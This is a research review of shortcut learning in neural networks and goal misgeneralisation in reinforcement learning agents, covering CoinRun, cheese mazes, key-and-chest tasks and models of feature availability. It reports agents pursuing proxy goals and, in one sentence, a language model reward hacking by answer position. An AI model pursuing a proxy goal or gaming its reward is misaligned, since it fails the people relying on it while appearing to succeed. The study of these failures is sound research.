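The Rescorla-Wagner rule would have given the photograph a small share of the prediction. It may get almost none partly because learning about a feature in a deep network speeds up as it progresses, as in the two-weight example. Suppose two cues have signal strengths that would give learning rates in a ratio of five to one, and each cue passes through two weights in succession. If both products of weights start at one thousandth, the weaker cue ends with about 1% of the prediction, instead of the 17% it would get under the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Smaller starting weights reduce its share further.

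In his doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) got networks to use the photographs by blocking what earlier networks had learned. He trained a four-layer network normally and found the three input directions that each layer responded to most strongly. He then started a new network and removed those directions from its weights and from every gradient step, so that it had to learn something else. Each further round blocked three more directions per layer.

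To see which half of the image a network was using, Yunis replaced the digit with one from the other class without changing the correct answer. In the first rounds, this caused errors on nearly 100% of the images, while swapping the photograph made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the photograph caused errors on more than 60%, and swapping the digit mattered much less. The first network's strongest directions looked like detectors for the two digits. Later networks used increasingly fine details of the digits, and then used the photographs once the digits had few usable signals left.

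The later networks also made more errors on ordinary new images, because the photographs are harder to classify. The procedure provides alternatives to the first rule a network learns, but a designer still has to know which rule to keep, since the later networks would have been worse in every way if the digit had been the intended cue.

The method also failed on a larger scale. Yunis trained groups of networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested how useful their combined internal features were for a different image task. Networks trained with forbidden directions reached 30.4% accuracy, hardly better than the 29.8% of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. He suspects that the networks relearned the same features in rearranged form. When he instead penalised each new network for representing images the same way as an earlier one, accuracy rose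 to 35.7%. None of the variants he tried improved language models.

### Predictivity and availability

The digit and the photograph were almost equally reliable guides, so the networks could ignore one of them and still do just as well in training. Shah and colleagues also trained networks on data with a simple feature that could predict at most 95% of the labels and several complex features that each predicted all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed it, networks with the same designs learned the complex features and scored 100%.

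Measuring how far ease can outweigh reliability requires varying the two separately. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data for this purpose in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a potential shortcut $z_s$. Each number is drawn at random with a mean of *y* times a constant μ and a standard deviation of 1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

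They varied availability, meaning ease of use, mainly by amplification. The network does not see the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = a_s z_s\, w_s + a_c z_c\, w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and $a_s$ and $a_c$ set how strongly each feature appears. Raising $a_s$ makes the shortcut larger in the input without making it a better guide. They also varied how many random nonlinear layers a feature had passed through before it reached the network, since a scrambled feature is harder to recover.

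Some use of a shortcut is reasonable, because a less reliable cue can still add information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They presented 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, including many in which the two pointed to different labels. If $A_s$ and $A_c$ are the shares of decisions that match the sign of each feature, the shortcut-bias score amounts to

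$$\text{bias} = 2(A_s - A_c)_{\text{network}} - 2(A_s - A_c)_{\text{best}}.$$

When both features have a predictivity of 0.9, the best classifier treats them equally, so its term in the score is zero. A network that followed only the shortcut would match the shortcut every time and the core feature half the time, for a score of 1.

Networks preferred the more available feature when the two were equally predictive, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one setting, this shortcut feature was right 85% of the time on its own and was 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature. The best classifier for such data gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut and is right about 91% of the time. A network that relies on the shortcut therefore does worse even on new examples of the same kind as its training data.

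The bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. It was also much larger in networks with ReLU or tanh activations than in linear networks, which have no activation function. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. For a simplified ReLU network with one hidden layer, they derived that the feature with the larger product *a*μ has more influence. By this formula, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 outweighs a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once it is more than about 1.24 times as strong. But the derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

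Hermann and colleagues found the same thing in images. They encoded the two features as the colours of a circle and a square, and the network favoured the larger shape even when it was less reliable. In photographs of birds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and made the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background then fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy again.

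This may be why image classifiers so often rely on backgrounds and textures, which cover more of a picture than the object does. The low-frequency shortcuts that Şirin and colleagues found also made classifiers vulnerable to fog, which mainly changes low frequencies. Adding fog to the texture images cut accuracy by as much as 70%, while blurring them, which removes high frequencies, had little effect.

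The effect of availability also depends on the type of network. *Sometimes less is more* used parity rules, making a rule less available by adding bits and less predictive by flipping some of the answers. Transformers did better than networks made of plain layers when answers were flipped, but worse when rules were long. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and were trained differently, so the network design may not be the only cause of these differences.

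In one test, five short rules each predicted 60% of the answers and one longer rule predicted them all. With 8,000 examples, both types of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but mostly failed to use the perfect rule when it involved ten or more bits. In another test with only two rules, both types learned to use the better one when they had at least 80,000 examples. This fits the theory of Marty and colleagues, in which more data can justify a more complex rule.

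The kernel account suggests a way to measure availability in real photographs, where nobody has set an amplification. Lim and colleagues took the labels that a shortcut would assign and calculated how closely they matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest. For a row of labels *g* and a kernel *K*, the measure is

$$A(K, g) = \frac{g^{\top} K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert}.$$

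In photographs of birds and of celebrities, the shortcut labels were more available than the correct ones, though less predictive. When the shortcut was a coloured patch in the corner of a digit image, enlarging the patch made it more available, much as amplification did in the artificial data.

The measure does not yet predict shortcuts before training, because Lim and colleagues identified the shortcut labels by inspecting what trained networks had predicted. A real network's kernel also changes during training, so a high value may partly reflect what the network has learned. A stronger test would be to calculate the availability of many candidate features before training and then check which ones the network learned to use.

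### Why linear learners can escape the bias

The cues in an overshadowing experiment always agree, while the cues in Hermann and colleagues' experiments sometimes conflict. This difference may explain why linear networks show almost no bias, even though the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which also describes a linear learner, gives most of the strength to the more salient cue.

If two cues always agree, any split of strength between them that adds up to 1 predicts the outcome perfectly. The learner stops at the first such split it reaches, and the learning rates determine which one that is. If each cue makes its own errors, only one split predicts best. Any other split leaves an error on the examples where the cues disagree, and this error keeps shifting strength between the cues.

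The earlier pair of cues, with learning rates of 0.5 and 0.1, illustrates both cases. The outcome and each cue are either +1 or −1. In the first case, both cues always match the outcome. In the second, each cue matches it 90% of the time, independently of the other. The table gives the cues' average strengths.

| Steps | Always agree: salient cue | Always agree: faint cue | Separate errors: salient cue | Separate errors: faint cue |
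|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the second case, salience determines only how long the learner takes to reach an equal division.

Nonlinear networks train on the same conflicting examples, but a network with enough weights can also remove the error by memorising the cases in which the shortcut fails and using the shortcut everywhere else. This probably happened in the experiment with the imperfect simple feature. That feature could account for at most 95% of the labels, yet the networks got between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples right and only about 95% of new ones. Once they had memorised the exceptions, little error remained from which to learn the complex features.

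Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, but only in the narrower sense that slightly changing the amplification affects the size of the network's output and not its pattern. The proof assumes so little scatter that the two features practically never conflict. In that case, their formula gives each feature a weight proportional to *a*²μ, so the amplified feature dominates, as in overshadowing. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof that linear networks can resist a shortcut.

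Lim and colleagues found that linear networks prefer common features. The shortcut-bias score would not detect this preference, because the best linear classifier has it too.

### Availability without a crossover

These network studies vary the cues but not the kind of outcome, so they measure availability, the counterpart of salience. None of them shows a crossover like the one Garcia and Koelling found in rats. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce such a crossover, because its learning rate is the product of one number for the cue and another for the outcome.

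How easily a network can use a feature may depend on what it has to compute from it. Testing this requires outcomes that differ in kind. An experimenter could pair digits with photographs, then train some networks to sort the pairs into two classes and others to estimate a quantity from the same pairs. The digit and the photograph would be equally predictive in each task. If the first group relied on the digit and the second on the photograph, how easily each cue can be extracted from the input could not by itself explain the difference. Swapping the labels "car" and "truck" would not test this, because the weights leading to both labels start as random draws from the same distribution.

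## Which goals reinforcement learning agents pick up in games and mazes

In the computer game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They could still get past the enemies and obstacles, but they were using those skills for the wrong goal. This was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation.

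The intended goal was to reach the coin, and the proxy goal was to move right. Pursuing either earned the same reward in every training level, just as pursuing redness or the cross shape does in the red-cross mazes.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin may be in its path. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how often this happens. A standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a baseline agent that could not respond to the coin got it in 55.5%. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

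The agent might have learned the proxy "reach the wall" rather than "move right". Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Their agents also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the component that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no noticeable difference. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies, "reach the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the agent's behaviour.

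### What made the proxies easy

Langosco and colleagues built two more tasks in which a proxy goal replaced the intended one. In the first, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the second, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and this ratio was reversed in the test. The agent then went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

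*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes further cases. In one, an agent gained a point for each apple, lost a point whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in episodes of 25 moves almost always had monsters around them during training. In later episodes of 200 moves, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than agents trained in long episodes. In another case, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, alongside a partner that always visited them in the correct order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own score.

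| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | What may have made the proxy easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Move right | It does not require recognising a coin |
| Cheese in a maze | Reach the cheese | Go to the top right corner | The corner is in the same place in every maze |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Keys were scarce, so each one soon led to a reward |
| Apples and monsters | Collect apples, and shields only when needed | Collect shields | Monsters were almost always present in training |
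| Spheres in a hidden order | Visit them in the right order | Follow the partner | Copying replaces a costly search |

The last column is mostly conjecture. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or that offer success more often. Their results fit this expectation, but they did not separately measure how easy each goal was to learn. If the only evidence that a proxy is easier is that the agent learned it, ease cannot explain why the agent learned it. Researchers could measure ease independently by training one group of agents on levels where only the coin's appearance reveals where the reward is, and another on levels where only its position does, and counting the episodes each group needs to learn the task.

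In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) reproduced the basic effect in their own versions of the cheese and key tasks. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect in a language model, which learned to choose multiple-choice answers by their position because position had predicted the right answer in training.

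At least one of the mice acquired two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained with the cheese always in a five-by-five area at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, and it went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. A formula based on three distances predicted its choice in 82.4%. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after accounting for walking distance.

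### Colour, shape and luck

In the tasks so far, the proxy was a different kind of thing from the intended goal, such as a place instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

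In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a more mundane explanation. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes, which cut the time to train an agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents, many of which differed only in the random seed, the number that determines an agent's starting weights and its sequence of training mazes.

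Most of the first hundred agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, however, many preferred the line and others the gem. The likely reason is that a digital image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid. Against a black background, this affects later choices as follows:

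| Grid the agent uses | Yellow gem | Green line | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Invisible | Gem |
| Green | Visible | Visible, and shaped like the training goal | Line |

Both agents may have learned the same kind of rule from different grids, though an observer who saw only these choices would conclude that the first cared about colour and the second about shape. Nothing in training favoured one grid over the other. If the agents did learn the same kind of rule, an agent's choice between a red and a green line should predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The first choice did predict the second, but it accounted for only 56% of the variation, so some agents had learned something else as well.

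Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again varying only the seed. One of them navigated competently but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained only one agent could not tell whether it was typical or the rare exception.

Seeds also affect how skilled an agent becomes. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that identically trained grid-world agents reached their goals in 26% to 67% of tests. Because skill varies with the seed, Ramanauskas and Şimşek also recorded how long each agent took to reach any object.

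### What an earlier goal leaves behind

Brown and Young studied how an agent's first goal affects a second goal it is later trained on, using the mazes of coloured shapes described at the start. They first trained twelve agents, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 more agents, or 108 in all. Each stage of training lasted 3 million moves.

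A second analysis added 190 agents. Some of their training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that carried no reward. All 298 agents took the 276 tests described in the first section, in which one score per object predicted about 90% of the choices not used to fit the scores. Some of the test objects had a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to seek.

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature, such as redness, by averaging the agent's scores for all objects with that feature. They found three main patterns in the first 108 agents.

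Shape usually outweighed colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes. The cross was the most influential feature. Black was the least influential, probably because the maze walls were also black. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The overall preference for shape is therefore an average across particular shapes and colours, and may not hold for other objects.

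It is also the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow line. The two experiments used different pictures and network designs, either of which could change how available a feature is. Neither experiment supports a general rule about whether agents learn colour or shape more easily.

Values learned in the first stage of training lasted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. This held across the two-stage agents, whether or not their two goals shared a feature. A likely reason is that the second set of mazes contained no blue diamonds, so going to one never reduced the agent's reward and training did not remove the tendency.

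When the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent's existing value for that feature grew stronger and inhibited learning about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued redness more highly but acquired a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent that had started with the red cross. This closely resembles blocking in animals, and gradient starvation within a single stage of training. For some pairs of goals, performance did not drop when the second stage began, because the agent was already seeking a feature of the new goal.

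The order of the stages could therefore matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it came second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten adjustable numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them.

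The model first describes each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. Two entries are 1 and the rest are 0. The value of an object is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where *S* is a table of fixed numbers that sets how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. The value is the sum of a colour's value and a shape's value.

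Next, the model turns values into choices. In a maze with objects *a* and *b*, the probability of reaching *a* first is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object before time runs out.

To simulate training on a goal, the model takes the probability *p* of reaching that goal when it is the only object in the maze, and adjusts *w* by small steps to increase

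$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term rewards success. The second is largest when *p* is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming completely reliable. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strong this second term is. Calculus gives the direction of each step:

$$\Delta w \;\propto\; (1 - \tau v)\; p(1-p)\; S^{\top}\phi.$$

The factor (1 − τ*v*) works like the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It is large when the goal has little value, and learning stops when it reaches zero at *v* = 1/τ. If a second stage follows, it starts from the *w* that the first stage produced. If the new goal already has some value, perhaps because it shares a colour with the old one, there is less left to learn.

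Every agent has the same *S*, τ and starting value of *w*. Brown and Young chose these values, 57 numbers in total, to make the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible.

#### A worked example

If every value starts at zero and training continues until learning stops, training on a goal φ gives any other object φ′ the value

$$v' = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'^{\top} M \phi}{\phi^{\top} M \phi}, \qquad M = SS^{\top}.$$

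*M* is a table of similarities between features. Training on a goal thus raises the value of other objects in proportion to their similarity to it. The fitted table includes these entries:

| | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 |
| Black | 0.485 | −0.300 |
| Plus | 0.587 | −1.025 |

Suppose the agent has learned to seek a red cross. The similarity of any object to that goal is the sum of the two rows for its features:

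- red cross: 4.516 − 0.414 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 12.570
- black cross: 0.485 − 0.300 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 8.653
- red plus: 4.516 − 0.414 + 0.587 − 1.025 = 3.664

The black cross therefore has about 0.69 (8.653/12.570) of the goal's value, and the red plus has about 0.29. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal's value is 1/0.698 = 1.43, and the values of the black cross and red plus are 0.99 and 0.42. In a maze with both, the model gives the agent a 52% chance of reaching the black cross first, a 29% chance of reaching the red plus first and a 19% chance of reaching neither. If the agent reaches at least one of them, the chance that it reaches the black cross first is about 64%.

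The size of this preference depends on the assumption that values start at zero. The fitted starting value is slightly negative, −0.372 for each of the ten numbers, which means an untrained agent tends not to reach objects. Starting from that value, the same calculation gives the black cross about 85% of the choices instead of 64%.

The model can also show how one goal inhibits another. This table applies the same equations to four training histories, again starting from zero.

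| Training | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Value of diamond shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first two rows reproduce the difference between the agents trained on a red cross and on a red diamond. In the third row, redness already gives the red cross some value when the second stage begins, so the cross shape ends with little more than a third of the value it has in the first row. In the fourth row, the agent was last trained on the red diamond, but the red cross, its old goal, is worth 1.85 and the diamond only 1.43. Under the model, this agent would usually go for the cross if both were present. Training on the red diamond raised the value of redness, which the red cross shares, and no maze in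 the second stage contained a cross.

#### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices with a score that is zero for perfect predictions. They compared their model with simpler versions of it and with two reference points.

| Prediction based on | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| No information, all outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
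| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Both stages in order (the full model) | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

An agent's earlier goal clearly matters, because leaving it out makes the predictions much worse. The order of the goals matters much less on average, but it can make a large difference when the goals share a feature. Brown and Young fitted the full model only to single-stage agents, yet it also predicted two-stage agents reasonably well. This is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to the single-stage data, because the model was not fitted to any two-stage training.

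All 298 agents shared the same network design, learning algorithm and type of maze. The network was convolutional, meaning it scanned images with small filters, and other researchers have found that such networks tend to classify objects by shape. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it could not represent an agent that wanted red crosses but neither red things nor crosses in general.

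Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse a preference, so the red-diamond agent or the blue-diamond agent might have turned out differently with another seed. The averages across many agents are less sensitive to the seed, because a chance effect in one agent is unlikely to recur in the others.

### Whether an agent has one identifiable goal

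All the results so far depend on attributing goals to agents based on their behavior. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such attribution can be objective. They begin with a mouse that walks to a piece of cheese. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and it might want it now or later. Each further test rules out some descriptions and leaves others. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goals shows how well a chosen model fits an agent, not a property of the agent itself.

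Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal definition that compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is pursuing a goal from a list of candidates, or it is following a fixed rule that responds to each situation without any goal. In a small grid, the comparison classified an agent that kept returning to the goal's old location as almost certainly goal-directed. It gave an agent that merely got stuck in new positions about a 7% probability of being goal-directed. These answers are sensible, but the researchers had to supply the list of candidate goals, which here meant reaching one square or another. A different list could have led to a different description of the same path.

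Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the network avoids this problem, because different networks can implement the same goal very differently, and part of what makes something a goal may lie in the environment. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

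This is weak evidence against finding goals inside agents. Raw weights are an unpromising place to look because many different weight settings compute the same function. The activity a network produces in response to an input is easier to interpret. In the maze agent that sometimes went for the corner, Mini and colleagues found eleven grids of internal activity that tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%. Setting just one of 32,768 internal values by hand could often send the agent towards a place with no cheese.

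These interventions show that the agent had an internal signal for the location of one of its goals, and that the signal affected its behaviour. But moving the real cheese steered the agent more effectively than any of the edits did, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it. A goal spread over many parts is harder to identify than one with a single location, as Rajcic and Søgaard would expect. In CoinRun, an observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have picked the wall, but the agent ran through it.

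Examining an agent's internal activity can answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to find its way to a goal square on a grid, and decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Those errors look more like mistakes about the grid's layout than signs of a different goal.

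However, decoding a map does not prove that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. Some of their clearest evidence about goals came from the model's behaviour. When they placed a key on grids that had no door to unlock, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

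Coherent behaviour is a partial answer to the objection. The scores for Brown and Young's agents predicted choices left out of the fitting, which they would not have done if attributing goals to the agents were only a way of telling stories about them. The scores could have failed this test, for example if an agent had preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Their success shows that the agents' preferences are a real regularity that an observer can discover and use. Shah and colleagues similarly define a goal by whether behaviour fits it, and require no internal representation. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions.

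Coherence does not show how an agent makes its choices. A network that planned a route to the best object could have the same scores as one that simply moved towards whichever object activated its filters most. Coherence also does not single out one description of the goal. Before the agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek were tested with green lines, "seeks yellow things" and "seeks things that are bright in the green grid" fitted some of them equally well. Many of the agents then chose a green line over a yellow gem, which only the second description allows. But a designer has to think of both descriptions before knowing that the test is needed.

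## How much evidence it takes to displace an easy goal

A designer can include cases where two goals call for different behaviour in training as well as in tests. How many of these cases an agent needs before its behaviour changes depends on how much harder the intended goal is to learn and how heavily training penalises the agent for following the easier goal in those cases.

### The price of a rule and of its errors

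Marty and colleagues propose that a network behaves as if it were compressing its training answers into the shortest possible message. The message first states a rule and then corrects the rule's errors. Stating the rule takes *L* bits, however many examples there are. The corrections take an average of *d* bits per example, where *d* is the rule's average loss, measured in bits. For *N* examples, the total is

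$$C(N) = L + N d.$$

Suppose a complex rule takes more bits to state than a simple one but makes fewer errors. The two messages are equally long when $L_{\text{simple}} + N d_{\text{simple}} = L_{\text{complex}} + N d_{\text{complex}}$, which gives the crossover

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{d_{\text{simple}} - d_{\text{complex}}}.$$

If the complex rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the simple rule but saves 0.2 bits per example, the two give messages of equal length at 10,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, the complex rule has saved only 1,000 bits, so the simple rule still gives the shorter message. With 20,000, the complex rule has saved 4,000 bits, which makes its message 2,000 bits shorter.

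The saving shrinks quickly as the simple rule becomes more reliable. The table still uses the 2,000 extra bits and assumes the complex rule is always right.

| How often the simple rule is right | Bits saved per example | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 2,500 examples |
| 90% | 0.47 | 4,300 examples |
| 99% | 0.081 | 25,000 examples |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 175,000 examples |
| 100% | 0 | None |

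The last row describes the red-cross mazes, where the harder goal saves nothing, so there is no crossover at any *N*.

### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on a task in which a network must decide whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher. The images came from two sources. In one, high digits were red and low digits were green, and in the other the colours were reversed. When three quarters of the images came from the same source, colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always did. Colour was much easier to learn, so the formula predicts that networks will use colour when trained on few images and shape when trained on many.

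To calculate the crossover, the researchers estimated the description length of each rule by prequential coding and measured its errors on ordinary images. They then trained new networks on sets of different sizes, shuffled one feature at a time across the test images, and recorded how far each network's accuracy fell. The observed crossover was the training set size at which shuffling shape began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling colour did.

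Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable, as the formula predicts. Across all versions of the task, including a harder one with watermarks, the correlation between predicted and observed crossovers was 0.976.

This strongly supports the formula as a predictor of which feature a network will use. It gives weaker support to the idea that networks minimise description length, because the estimates of that length came from how quickly similar networks learned each feature alone. The experiment therefore shows that learning speeds measured separately can predict which feature a network uses when both are present. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because each estimate requires training many networks from scratch.

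### When more data favours the wrong rule

In the harder version, each image had a watermark at its edge, a column of 32 black or white pixels drawn from a bank of random patterns specific to its environment. The two environments were now equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also reversed 15% of the labels, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 85% of the time. But a network that recognised the watermark could identify the environment and then predict the label from colour without error.

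With 50 patterns in each bank, the watermark rule requires memorising 100 patterns, so it is hard to learn. It also fails in any environment with unfamiliar watermarks. Networks used shape when trained on a moderate number of images, but switched to the watermark rule when trained on many. The switch took more images when the banks were larger and fewer when more labels were reversed.

More data therefore helps only up to a point if a complicated rule fits the training data better than the intended one. Suppose the intended rule takes 2,000 bits more than a shortcut and saves 0.2 bits per example, while an environment-specific rule takes 30,000 bits more than the intended rule and saves another 0.1 bits per example. The intended rule then gives the shortest message between 10,000 and 300,000 examples. If the environment-specific rule took only 500 bits more than the intended one, the intended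 rule would never give the shortest message, and the network would go straight from the shortcut to the environment-specific rule at about 8,300 examples.

Transformers show a similar change. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained them on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, each with a different mix of colours. A model could estimate the mix from the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn, or memorise the training urns, which predicts better on those urns but takes more bits to encode. With a moderate number of urns, models first learned the general method and later shifted towards memorisation.

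A formula that weighs errors against complexity, with only three fitted numbers, closely predicted the models' outputs throughout training. In this formula, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so doubling the extra complexity can more than double the training needed. Wider networks also memorised more, and behaved as if the penalty for complexity were smaller. An agent might likewise give up its intended goal late in training if a complicated proxy earned slightly more reward, though neither experiment involved an agent.

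### From labelled examples to levels of a game

Applying the formula to goals is an inference, because an agent in reinforcement learning has no right answers to compress. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, provide part of the missing link. They use regret, the difference between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. For an idealised learner that weighs the regret of each policy against its complexity, they derive a critical number of episodes *n*\* that satisfies

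$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{extra complexity of the better policy}}{\text{regret it saves per episode}}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this has the same form as the crossover for labelled examples. Complexity here is lower when a wider range of nearby weight settings gives almost the same regret, and it is not a number of bits.

Elliott and colleagues then trained real agents to find cheese on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agents typically learned in three stages:

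| Stage | Behaviour | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it is on a shortest route | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply at each change of stage, while complexity rose. A designer who stopped training during the second stage would have an agent with the wrong goal, even though the cheese was placed at random in more than half of its training episodes. The results match the theory only in broad outline, because we still don't know how gradient descent relates to the idealised learner.

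In most training, the levels that separate two goals are rare. If they make up a share *q* of all levels, and the intended goal saves an amount *s* in each, the average saving per level is *qs*. The simple crossover formula then gives

$$N^* = \frac{\Delta L}{q s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q N^* = \frac{\Delta L}{s},$$

where Δ*L* is the extra cost of the intended goal. The left side of the second equation is the number of separating levels the agent has seen, and the right side does not depend on how rare they are. Making these levels ten times rarer should thus require ten times as much training.

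### How rare the evidence can be

In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, and larger shares made this more likely still. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level, and it still learned to pursue coins anywhere.

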